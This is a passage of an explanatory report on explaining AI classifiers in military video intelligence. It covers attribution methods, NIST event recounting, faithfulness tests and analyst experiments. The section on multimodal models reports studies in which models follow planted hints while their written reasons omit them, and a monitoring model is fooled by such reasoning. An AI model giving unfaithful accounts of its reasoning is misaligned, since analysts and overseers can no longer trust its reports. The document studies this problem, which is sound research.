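Deep explanation uses the neural network itself as a source for the explanation. A team led by Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual neurons to things people can name, such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons responded to a picture, the software could write that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. A team at Berkeley trained additional networks to write explanations. These networks can write fluently, but they may only learn what people usually write about such pictures.

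The University of California, Los Angeles's interpretable model represented a scene as a graph of its parts, their positions and their order in time. For the trucks at the depot, "loading" would branch into a truck, cargo, a person and a movement that connects them. An analyst could follow the branches to find the part the system identified with the lowest confidence.

Model induction treats the classifier as a black box. Texas A&M University trained shallow models to imitate deep ones. Charles River Analytics systematically included and removed concepts that users had defined, then built a causal model of their effects. These methods suit a unit that buys its classifier from a vendor and can't look inside it, but the simpler model may behave differently from the original in the case the analyst cares about.

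### Scores that divide exactly

The last step of the invented unit's late fusion is an interpretable model. The example clip's fused score of 0.64 is a weighted sum, so it divides without any approximation:

- video: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- sound: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- text: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

If the analyst learns that the intercepted message came from another depot, she knows that 0.18 of the score depended on it. But she can't tell from the division what the score should be without the message. It would be either 0.46 or 0.66, depending on how the unit treats missing text.

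Whether a contribution counts for or against the event also depends on what the clip is compared with. Compared with a score of zero, sound adds 0.06, which is weak support for loading. If the average clip scores 0.4 on sound, then compared with that clip, this one's sound changes the total by 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.4), or −0.02, which is weak evidence against loading. Both figures are correct, so a display should show which comparison it uses.

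Some more complicated classifiers divide in the same way. Cheng, Liu and colleagues, in *SRI-Sarnoff AURORA System at TRECVID 2012 Multimedia Event Detection and Recounting*, explain the method for a support vector machine, a common classifier at the time. It scores a clip x by its similarity K to selected training clips xₗ, each with a weight αₗ:

f(x) = Σₗ αₗ K(x, xₗ) + b

If the similarity is itself a sum over features, K(x, z) = Σᵢ k(xᵢ, zᵢ), the software can add up the terms in a different order:

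f(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x) + b, where hᵢ(x) = Σₗ αₗ k(xᵢ, xₗᵢ)

Here hᵢ(x) is exactly what feature i contributes. The software sorts the features by hᵢ(x) and lists those with the largest values. The method fails for similarity measures that multiply the features together, because the effect of one feature then depends on all the others. Cheng and colleagues used such a measure for the features they built from named concepts, so the method would not give exact contributions for those classifiers.

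Feature names matter because an analyst can't interpret a statement such as "feature 7,312 contributed 0.2". Cheng and colleagues built more than 1,800 detectors for named concepts such as "person climbing" and "standing on top of bike". In NIST's 2012 test, on the 20 events that teams knew in advance, a version of their system using only unnamed features missed 26.8% of the relevant clips and raised false alarms on 3.0% of the others. A version using only named concepts and recognised words missed 32.3%, with false alarms on 3.4%. Combining both kinds of feature reduced misses to 26.1%, but an explanation in named concepts then covers only part of what produced the score.

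### Event recounting

Recounting presents contributions like these so an analyst can check them quickly. The system lists the moments, objects, sounds and words that support a detection, with pointers to where they occur in the clip. NIST added the task to its event evaluations in 2012. At first, the output was text only, and NIST accepted observations of the scene, people, animals, objects, activities, written words and non-speech sounds as evidence.

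NIST's *TRECVID 2013 Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2013) added pointers to where the evidence appears. Each piece of evidence came with a description, a confidence, an importance, its source, its place in the viewing order, and its start and end times. Visible evidence also had a box around it in the picture. A recounting of the invented clip might contain the following, if the video classifier's own score were also a plain sum.

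| Order | Evidence | Source | Time in clip | Confidence | Contribution to 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A soldier lifts a crate over the tailgate | Video | 0:41–0:44 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 2 | A message mentions a load | Text | Intercepted separately | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | The tailgate is open | Video | 0:30–1:10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | There is a truck | Video | 0:00–2:00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 5 | A reversing alarm sounds | Sound | 0:12–0:19 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

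Confidence and importance are separate because the system can be almost certain of something that hardly matters. For example, it is 99% sure that the clip shows a truck, but most clips without loading also show trucks. If the analyst goes to 0:41 and sees the soldier lifting the crate out of the truck, she can reject the alert immediately.

NIST's plan says only that the listed evidence should "ideally" be what the system used to detect the event. A system could therefore find the clip using features that have no names, then search it for items in the event kit, such as an open tailgate. The list would still help the analyst find the tailgate, but it wouldn't show her why the clip scored 0.64, which could have been because of the loading bay.

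*ISOMER*, the system that did best in the 2013 recounting task, came closer to the ideal. It used a linear event classifier to pick out the segments that best distinguished the event, then described them with concepts such as objects, actions and speech. Because many concept detectors were unreliable, it also filtered the descriptions. Filtering makes the list more readable, but it can hide mistakes that the analyst would want to see, such as a wrongly reported forklift that raised the score.

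Another solution is to let only the listed evidence affect the score. Lu's *Zero-Example Multimedia Event Detection and Recounting with Unsupervised Evidence Localization* describes a system that takes a written description of an event, selects the relevant concepts, ranks groups of frames by how well they match, and scores the clip from the top groups alone. On about 25,000 clips, the mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.098 with the three best groups, 0.046 with three random ones and 0.052 with every frame. Using only the best groups nearly doubled the result compared with using every frame, probably because most of an internet video has little to do with its main event. The score was still low, and the system had no training examples.

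NIST's *2014 TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection & Recounting Evaluation Plan* (2014) went further and required recountings to show how the system combined the evidence. Systems also had to mark "key evidence", the minimum needed to show that the clip contained the event. The plan illustrates this with a rule for tricks on a skateboard, surfboard or snowboard:

score = max(board, min(action, scene))

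Suppose a clip shows a surfboard leaning against a wall, and the scores are 0.9 for the board, 0.1 for a jumping or flipping action and 0.2 for a suitable scene. The rule takes the smaller of the last two, 0.1, and then the larger of that and 0.9, so the clip scores 0.9 even though nobody in it does anything. NIST offered the rule only as an illustration, but anyone who reads it can spot this fault before running it, which is hardly possible with thousands of learned weights. The rule also shows that a readable score doesn't have to be a sum.

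Some current models produce similar explanations themselves. *Open-o3-Video* (2025) describes a model that includes timestamps and bounding boxes in its written reasoning about a video, without using separate detectors. An analyst could use these to go straight to the evidence, as with a recounting.

### Why a network's score does not divide

Suppose the invented unit replaces late fusion with one network that processes all three media together, and the network also gives the clip a score of 0.64. To find out what each medium contributed to the score, the unit runs the network on versions of the clip with some media blanked out.

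With everything blank, the score is 0.04. Adding the text always raises it by 0.06. Adding only the video to a blank clip raises it by 0.30, and adding only the sound changes nothing, because alarms are common at any depot. But once the video is present, adding the sound raises the score by 0.24, because the network has learned to connect the end of the alarm with the man who then walks to the truck.

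The three media together account for 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. The table shows three ways to divide this among them.

| Method | Video | Sound | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one medium from the full clip | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Add one medium to a blank clip | 0.30 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Average over every order of adding them | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Removing media one at a time counts the joint effect of 0.24 twice, and adding them one at a time leaves it out. Only the average adds up correctly. It is known as the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to share out the gains of a group. With v(S) as the score when only the media in set S are present, and n media in all, the contribution of medium i is:

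φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The total is right, but the method splits the joint effect of 0.24 equally between video and sound by convention. Video and sound produce that effect together, and no experiment could show that 0.12 of it came from the alarm.

The method also assumes that "blank" has a clear meaning. The unit might replace the sound with silence, but the network may have learned to associate silence with a quiet depot, so the silence would also count as evidence. The number of runs doubles with each added input, so three media need eight runs and 20 segments of a clip need more than a million. Software therefore usually tries a random sample of combinations and estimates the rest.

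### Heat maps from gradients

A video frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high has about two million pixels, far too many to remove in every combination. The quickest alternative is to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Software gets all two million values from one backward pass through the network, much like the passes used in training, and highlights in colour the pixels with the largest values.

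The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which can differ from the effect of removing it. If the network converts its total into a score s between 0 and 1 with the formula used in training, the gradient contains the factor s(1 − s). This factor falls from 0.25 when the score is 0.5 to about 0.01 when the score is 0.99, so the gradient weakens as the classifier becomes more certain. Taking the gradient of the total instead of the score avoids this, but the gradient can shrink in a similar way deeper in the network. Maps of single pixels also tend to look like scattered dots.

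Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, gives smoother maps. Raytheon BBN's team used it in DARPA's programme. It works on the last layer of a convolutional network that still has a spatial layout, where each of many small grids Aᵏ responds to a different pattern:

1. Run the frame through the network and keep the grids.
2. For the category of interest, with total y, average the gradient over the Z cells of each grid: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
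3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together and set negative values to zero: map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).
4. Stretch the result to the size of the frame and display it as colours.

The map can't show detail smaller than one grid cell. If the grid has 14 cells across a frame 1,920 pixels wide, each cell is about 137 pixels wide. A truck 40 pixels long fits inside one cell along with the soldiers and their crates, so a red patch there can't show which of them affected the classification. Cropping the picture around the truck and running the network again would help. Setting negative values to zero also removes evidence against the event, such as a closed tailgate, from the map. That evidence would be especially useful to an analyst looking for false alarms.

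### Masking and local models

Masking methods cover parts of the picture and record how the score changes. Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, or RISE, covers random patches of the frame several thousand times. The importance of a pixel p is, in effect, the average score over the runs that left it visible:

importance(p) = [1 / (Nq)] Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p)

N is the number of masks, q is the average share of the frame that a mask leaves visible, f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) is the score of the frame under mask i, and Mᵢ(p) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel p visible and 0 if it doesn't. The method needs no access to the inside of the network, but it is slow. Explaining the invented unit's 1,089 alerts with 4,000 masks and only one frame per clip would take about 4.4 million runs of the network.

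*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies RISE to a naval scenario. A submarine's periscope camera picks up an unfamiliar vessel. A classifier trained on 20 classes of ship assigns 28% to "training ship", which the white paper treats as rather civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. The software warns the officer that the classification is inconclusive and offers a heat map for each class.

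The map for the military class highlights something at the bow, while the map for the civilian class highlights the rigging. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

The maps helped by directing the officer to a small part of the picture, but the officer had to recognise the object as a harpoon and know that a harpoon suggests a whaler. The 28% was not a nearly correct answer, because the vessel was not a training ship and the classifier had apparently never seen a whaler. The low scores were more informative than the ranking. The white paper built the scenario around one specially chosen stock photograph, so it shows how a heat map can help but not how often one would.

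Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME, also experiments with the input, but it fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues published it in 2016, and DARPA's programme took it as an early example of model induction. For a picture, it works like this:

1. Divide the frame into patches of similar colour.
2. Make many copies with random patches switched off, and run the classifier on each.
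3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum g of the patches to the classifier's scores f, and keep only a few patches.
5. Highlight the patches with the largest weights.

Step 4 chooses the g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is one of the altered copies, π(z) is its closeness to the original and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many patches.

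LIME assumes that a sum describes the classifier well near this one picture. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 when both the crates and the open tailgate are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If all four combinations of shown and hidden patches count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each patch a weight of 0.35. For a picture with only the crates, that sum predicts about 0.28, but the classifier's real score is 0.1. To the analyst, each patch seems to raise the score on its own, although neither does. The software can report how well the sum fits, and a poor fit should warn her not to rely on the weights.

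### Concepts, contrasts and past examples

A heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is about. If it marks the back of a truck, the classifier may have responded to the crates, the open tailgate or the colour of the tarpaulin. One remedy is to test for a named concept inside the network. The unit collects pictures with crates and pictures without them, runs both sets through the network and records the numbers at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction v that best separates the two sets. For any clip, the effect of "more crate" on the loading score is

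sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the clip's numbers at that layer and h calculates the loading score from them. If the sensitivity is positive for 95% of the loading clips, crates generally raise the score. The unit should repeat the procedure with random sets of pictures, because even a meaningless direction will sometimes give a high figure. The method also finds only the concepts someone thinks to test. A unit that tests crates, tailgates and forklifts may never think of the loading bay.

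Software can explain why a classifier chose "loading" over the next most likely category by comparing the evidence for each. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for loading and for unloading. Visible crates add 2.0 to both totals, and an open tailgate adds 1.0 to both. Movement towards the truck adds 1.5 to loading and subtracts 0.5 from unloading. The totals are 4.5 for loading and 2.5 for unloading, and the movement accounts for the whole difference. An explanation of the loading score alone would list the crates first because they contribute most to it, even though they don't help distinguish loading from unloading. With the comparison, the analyst knows to check which way the crates moved.

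*A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar contrast for unusual events in drone images, such as a bus on a bike path. The operator would receive a decision, a comparison of expected and observed behaviour, and a confidence level. A developer investigating false alarms would instead get highlighted regions, or the change in the image that would have altered the decision.

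Past examples can also explain a result. Raytheon BBN's system retrieved cases from its training data that supported its answer. Software can do this by comparing the network's internal values for a new clip with those for the training clips, then showing the closest matches. If a clip of soldiers washing a truck wrongly triggered an alert, and the five closest training clips all show the same loading bay, an analyst can guess that the network responded to the location rather than the activity.

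The closest clips aren't necessarily the ones that caused the result, however. To find those, software can estimate how the error on the new clip would change if a training clip had counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

L is the error that training is meant to reduce, and H is a matrix that describes how the error curves around the trained weights. A large positive value means that the training clip made the new error worse, and such clips are worth checking for wrong labels. The formula assumes that training ended at a stable minimum. For large networks, this is only roughly true, and H is far too big to calculate in full. In DARPA's programme, Rutgers University instead selected the training examples that would best teach a person how the model decides.

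### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation may look worse than an unfaithful one. If a classifier relies on the loading bay, a faithful map will mark the bay, and the analyst may think the map is broken. A map that marked the crates would be more convincing but would hide the problem. Asking people whether a map looks sensible therefore doesn't test whether it is faithful.

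The most direct test is to delete the highlighted evidence and see whether the result changes. It needs a comparison, because covering any part of a picture may upset a classifier:

gap = share of results that change after deleting the highlighted parts − share that change after deleting random parts of the same size

Suppose the unit covers the highlighted 5% of the picture in each of its 90 true alerts, and 60 of them fall below the threshold. When it covers random areas of the same size instead, 12 do. The difference is 48 of the 90 alerts, or 53 percentage points, so the highlighted parts mattered to the classification. If 12 alerts fell below the threshold in both cases, the highlighting would be no better than chance.

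The opposite test keeps the highlighted parts and deletes everything else. It is useful because the deletion test alone can be misleading. If two soldiers each carry a crate and either soldier is enough to trigger the alert, deleting one leaves the alert in place, even though the classifier used him.

Deletion tests have other weaknesses. Covering the back of a truck with a black rectangle may make it look as if it is carrying cargo under a tarpaulin, which raises the score. Filling the gap with a plausible background is better, though the software that does this may add something that wasn't in the scene. In video, a crate deleted from one frame is still visible in the next, so the test must remove it from the whole clip. RISE builds its maps by masking, so deletion tests, which also use masking, are likely to favour it over methods that use gradients.

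Another check is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time from the output backwards, and draw the map again. A map that stays nearly the same can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), found that some popular methods failed this check. Guided backpropagation, a way of sharpening gradient maps, produced much the same map with random weights, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The methods that failed mostly traced the edges in the image. This kind of failure is easy to miss because a neat outline of a truck is what an analyst expects to see.

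A map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong place, so passing the check is only a minimum requirement. The unit can learn more by testing the explanation method on a classifier whose fault it already knows. It could train one on loading clips that all come from a single bay, then confirm that it raises alerts for empty trucks parked there. If the explanation method marks the crates, it has failed, because this classifier responds to the bay.

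### Written reasons from multimodal models

Current multimodal models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Some write out their reasoning before answering, and others give reasons afterwards if a user asks. Either way, the model generates the explanation word by word, and the text is not guaranteed to describe the calculation behind the answer. Nejadgholi and colleagues write that explanations produced by prompting tend to favour plausibility over faithfulness.

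*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) distinguishes whether a written reason is consistent with the decision, whether it matches the image, and whether the decision is sensitive to it. For example, a model might answer "loading, because a soldier is lifting a crate over the tailgate". That reason may be consistent with the decision and match the image even if the model would still have answered "loading" if the soldier were not in the image.

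Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test the last property by editing the picture. Their software:

1. asks the model a question about an image, then asks for the reason;
2. has a language model extract the visual features that the reason mentions;
3. has an image editor change one feature and leave the rest alone, for example by replacing a doctor's stethoscope with headphones;
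4. asks the original question about the edited image, and requests a reason again.

A language model then checks separately whether the new answer fits the change and whether the new reason reflects it. A feature scores 1 if both do and 0 otherwise. On 120 examples, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures depend heavily on which language model extracts the features and awards the points. When Ding and colleagues used a different one, Gemini's score fell from 0.674 to 0.555. The test can also be too strict. A man in a white coat in a hospital is probably still a doctor without his stethoscope, so a model may be right to keep its answer. All of the models tested are at least a year old.

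In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) apply the deletion test to video. They trained small models (two to three billion parameters) to answer questions by listing pieces of evidence, each with a time and a box. They then blacked out the boxes and counted how many correct answers became wrong. For comparison, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

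| What they blacked out | Animated objects that collide | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| The boxes the model listed | 9.7% of correct answers became wrong | 2.3% |
| Random boxes of the same size | 4.5% | 2.1% |

On the real videos, the listed boxes mattered hardly more than random ones. They still passed the usual check on both sets because they generally marked the right objects. The boxes probably mattered so little mainly because the objects stayed visible in other frames. A typical object was visible in 14 of the 16 frames the model received, but the model listed it in only two. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy blacked out the object in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, against 5.5% for the comparison.

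A box of this kind still helps an analyst find something worth watching, but it is poor evidence that what is inside the box was necessary for the classification. The same would apply to the invented clip, where the truck is in view for two minutes and a box might mark it for two seconds.

A model's written reasons may also leave out what influenced its answer. Researchers test this by planting a misleading hint, such as a sentence recommending a wrong answer or a mark beside that answer in the picture. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that models, including those trained specifically to reason, rarely mentioned subtle hints in images and mentioned explicit hints in text more often.

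Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What They Say* that a model can mention misleading hints more often in its explanations without getting better at resisting them. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL, a Chinese open-weight model, named the colour of a shape in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without a hint. With a misleading mark on the image, it gave the wrong answer suggested by the mark in 44 scenes, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the mark. When the researchers added a misleading sentence as well, the model gave the wrong answer in 49 scenes, and only six of those explanations mentioned neither hint. Another 35 mentioned the sentence but not the mark.

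Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any hints didn't reliably help. On 40 of the scenes, the number of wrong answers that didn't mention the hint fell from six to zero, but the model still gave the wrong answer for 39 of them.

Newer commercial models varied widely in smaller tests. GPT-6 Luna followed the hints in 19 of 22 cases on one task and never mentioned them, but followed them in none of 48 cases on another. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned them every time. The tests are too small to rank the models, but they show that results on one task may not hold on another.

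Longer written reasoning can make it harder to tell what a model based its answer on. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut off the written reasoning of 18 models at successive points and checked which answer each model favoured. The models often settled on their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and the later steps mostly reinforced it. Models trained to reason corrected more of their early mistakes than the others did.

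In a further test, a second model read the reasoning and judged whether the text or the image had led to the answer. With ordinary models, it could often identify a misleading sentence as the cause because the stated reasons contradicted the image. Models trained to reason mentioned the hints more openly, but their long explanations could also present a hint as part of a careful reading of the image. When the second model was not told about the hint, it often mistook these explanations for real visual reasoning.

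*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a related failure in which the model's attention is on the right region but its text describes that region wrongly. A heat map showing attention on the truck therefore can't confirm a sentence about what the soldiers are doing there.

Intelligence displays contain many potential hints. A detector may already have drawn a box around a truck, a caption may label the scene "loading", and the analyst may type that she thinks the soldiers are loading ammunition. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that even a user's casual guess shifted the models' answers. The unit can test for this by asking a neutral question about the original clip, without the box or the caption, and comparing the answers. If the model answers "loading" only when the caption is present, the caption affects the answer, even if the model's written reasons don't mention it.

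## Testing whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

An explanation can be faithful and still not help an analyst, who may ignore it, misread it, or stop checking because a heat map looks neat. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to run an experiment comparing people's decisions with and without the explanation, on items whose right answers the researchers already know.

### Setting up the experiment

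Gunning and Aha list the four conditions that DARPA planned for its teams' experiments:

- **No explanation:** participants use the explainable system but see only its results.
- **Full explanation:** the system explains every result.
- **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out some of the explanation, such as the heat map, so that researchers can tell which parts matter.
- **Baseline:** participants use a state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself.

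The first two conditions use the same model, so any difference between them comes from the explanation. Comparing the first condition with the baseline shows whether making the model explainable has reduced its accuracy. The comparison between full explanation and the baseline should matter most to a unit deciding what to buy.

The list has no group of analysts who work without AI. Such a group would show whether the system helps at all, since a good explanation may only prevent some of the mistakes that a poor classifier causes.

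DARPA also wanted several measures of success, because an explanation might do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | How researchers test it |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants rate how clear and useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Participants predict what the system will do with new items, or describe its strengths and weaknesses |
| Task performance | Researchers compare participants' decisions with the right answers |
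| Appropriate trust | Researchers count how often participants accept the system's correct results and reject its wrong ones |
| Correcting errors | Participants find the system's mistakes and try to fix them |

DARPA treated the last as extra credit. It may be more important than that for an intelligence unit, because an analyst who can say why an alert was wrong gives the developers information they can use to improve the system.

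The number of wrong results usually determines how large the experiment has to be. Suppose a unit wants to know whether an explanation lowers the share of wrong results that analysts reject from 60% to 45%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it needs about 170 judgments of wrong results in each group. If the system is wrong on a fifth of the items, each group has to make about 860 judgments, which takes 22 analysts judging 40 items each. The unit actually needs more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Few units can spare that many analysts, which is one reason most of the evidence comes from people who aren't analysts.

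### Why satisfaction and overall accuracy can mislead

Asking users whether they like an explanation is easy, and researchers do it often. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles on how users respond to explanations. They cite an earlier review in which questionnaires asked mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. The answers record users' impressions, so a participant can sincerely report that an explanation was clear and useful even if it led her to accept a false alarm.

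Overall accuracy is a better measure, but it can hide the same problem. In the invented test below, analysts judge 100 alerts, 80 of which are correct.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that analysts accept (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong alerts that analysts reject (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 82 |

The explanations have made the analysts more willing to agree with the system. Accuracy rises by six points, but only because the system is usually right. The analysts also accept 14 false alarms instead of 8, though a report on the test could still call the explanations a success.

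If r is the share of alerts that are right, the effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = r × (change in share of correct alerts accepted) + (1 − r) × (change in share of wrong alerts rejected)

Here the explanations raise accuracy by 0.15 when an alert is right and lower it by 0.30 when it is wrong, so they help overall only if more than two thirds of the alerts are right. In a queue where 8% are right, as in the search for loading trucks, they would cut the same analysts' correct decisions from about 62 in 100 to about 35. An experiment should report results for right and wrong alerts separately, and anyone who reads only the total should ask how often the system was right.

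### Experiments on automation bias in military settings

Researchers have run few experiments on automation bias with military participants. In one of the most recent, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point made decisions in May 2025 with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken part in an earlier experiment.

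Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the earlier study, told Defense One (2026) that the cadet results suggest training could reduce automation bias among military personnel. He added that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may differ from the public in age, schooling and motivation as well as training. Comparing an algorithm's advice with a person's also does not show what an explanation would have added.

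In the earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. More knowledge of AI did not steadily improve judgment. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

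The experiment suggests that a unit should test its analysts after a one-day course on AI instead of assuming that the course has worked. Such a course might move soldiers from distrust to overconfidence, but the experiment doesn't establish that it would, because it compared different people and did not teach anyone.

Case studies support similar remedies, though they give less certainty about causes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and recommends changes to training, design and procedures. It defines automation bias as over-reliance that can persist "even in the face of contradictory information", so explanations may not cure it. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of a picture, for example, is contradictory information, but it helps only a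 user who takes it into account.

### NIST's tests of event recountings

NIST's evaluations of event recounting are the published tests closest to an analyst's daily work. For three years, NIST gave human judges the lists of evidence the systems produced.

In 2012 the judges were experienced video analysts and staff of the Linguistic Data Consortium. They first read each recounting without seeing the clip and tried to identify which of five events it described. Then they received six clips of the same event and tried to match each recounting to its clip. This tested whether the descriptions were specific, but not whether they helped anyone reject a false alarm, because every clip contained the event.

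NIST fixed this in 2013 with a test that used ten judges, ten systems and ten events, such as changing a tyre or getting a vehicle unstuck (Fiscus, Sanders and colleagues, 2013, *Multimedia Event Detection and Multimedia Event Recounting Tasks*). For each event, NIST chose six clips that the systems had flagged, four correctly and two wrongly. A judge read the event's definition and the list of evidence, watched or listened to each excerpt, and decided whether the clip contained the event. The judge could also answer that this evidence didn't give enough information, which counted as a wrong answer.

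Two teams published their scores:

| | Raytheon BBN | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions that were correct | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| Judging time as a share of the clips' length | 50.6% | 41.8% |
| Quality of the descriptions, from 0 to 4 | 1.78 | 2.53 |

Raytheon BBN Technologies (2013) and SRI (2013) both showed large time savings. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because four of every six clips were correct detections, and a judge who always answered "yes" without reading anything would have been right about 67% of the time. Judges who said they couldn't tell lowered the scores, so the figures don't prove that the recountings were useless. But they give no evidence that the judges could separate true alerts from false alarms, and NIST broke accuracy down by team and by event, not by whether the system had been right.

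Better descriptions didn't clearly lead to better decisions either. SRI's descriptions scored much higher than Raytheon BBN's, but judges were almost equally accurate with both. Over, Fiscus and colleagues (2013), in *TRECVID 2013*, compared the three measures across all the systems and found no association between accuracy and judging time. They warned that other apparent patterns might be "just the eye playing tricks". One system described every piece of evidence with the same words, "visual content matches examples". Some judges complained that the questions were confusing and the task tedious.

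Sanders, Joy and Fiscus (2014), in *Multimedia Event Recounting (MER)*, report that for the 2014 test NIST chose about 15 highly ranked clips for each of ten events and collected about five judgments of each recounting. Judges rated on a five-point scale how strongly the key evidence convinced them that the event had happened. For every team, the judges found the evidence more convincing when the clip did contain the event.

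That is the best result in the series because it means the evidence carried some information about whether the system was right. By contrast, *BBN VISER TRECVID 2014 Multimedia Event Detection* (2014) gives as its headline figure that 65% of evaluators found the key evidence from Raytheon BBN's system convincing. A high figure is desirable only for true detections, since evidence that convinces people of a false alarm is worse than no evidence.

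Two smaller findings from 2014 matter for the design of displays. The systems' confidence in a piece of evidence wasn't consistently related to whether the judges thought its description was accurate, so an analyst couldn't have used it to decide what to check first. The excerpts could also be very short. One team's key evidence took up 8% of the clips' total length, or about ten seconds of a two-minute clip, while another's took up 43%. Sanders and colleagues caution that the teams defined key evidence differently.

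The judges also rated the queries, which listed the things each system had looked for. Sanders would have rated many of the queries lower. He suspected that the judges liked any query full of plausible objects and actions, and paid little attention to what it left out.

None of these tests had a control group that watched the whole clip or saw only a score. They can show that one recounting was better than another, but not that analysts did better with recountings than they would have without them. A separate task in 2013 came closer to measuring how much a person adds. Seven teams searched airport surveillance video both automatically and with a person who had up to 25 minutes for each event. Over and colleagues report that the person's involvement lowered the error cost for six of the seven teams, in three cases by 30%, 45% and 84%. Having time to look at the results apparently helped considerably,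 even without an explanation.

### What DARPA's teams found with video, images and text

The University of Texas at Dallas team studied event classification in a harmless setting, cooking videos. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked people to check whether kitchen rules had been followed, with help from a system that recognised activities in the videos. Participants who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated the system.

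Demonstrations of new software normally begin with the cases it handles well, but that order produced more mistakes. An instructor could instead start with cases it handles badly, such as the clips of soldiers washing trucks.

Results with still images were mixed. SRI's team studied visual question answering, in which a system answers a written question about a picture. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) asked people to predict whether the system's answer would be accurate. Explanations improved these predictions, especially when the answer was wrong, which is the improvement an analyst most needs. *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used a related game in which players asked a system questions to guess which picture its answers were about. Players succeeded more often when the system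 explained its answers, but explanations they rated as incorrect or unhelpful could make them do worse than they did with no explanation.

Researchers at Georgia Tech, part of Raytheon BBN's team, had less encouraging results on the same kind of task. *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) found that the existing types of explanation it tested did not help people predict the system's answers or failures. People did predict better when they could practise and see the system's actual answers. A unit could easily copy this method, because it needs only a set of old results with known answers.

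For text, Texas A&M's team built an assistant that flagged false news stories. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations helped participants form a realistic idea of the assistant's limits and adjust their trust accordingly. This result may not extend to drone video, because words highlighted in a short article are easier to evaluate than a coloured patch on a distant truck.

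### Evidence from game-playing agents

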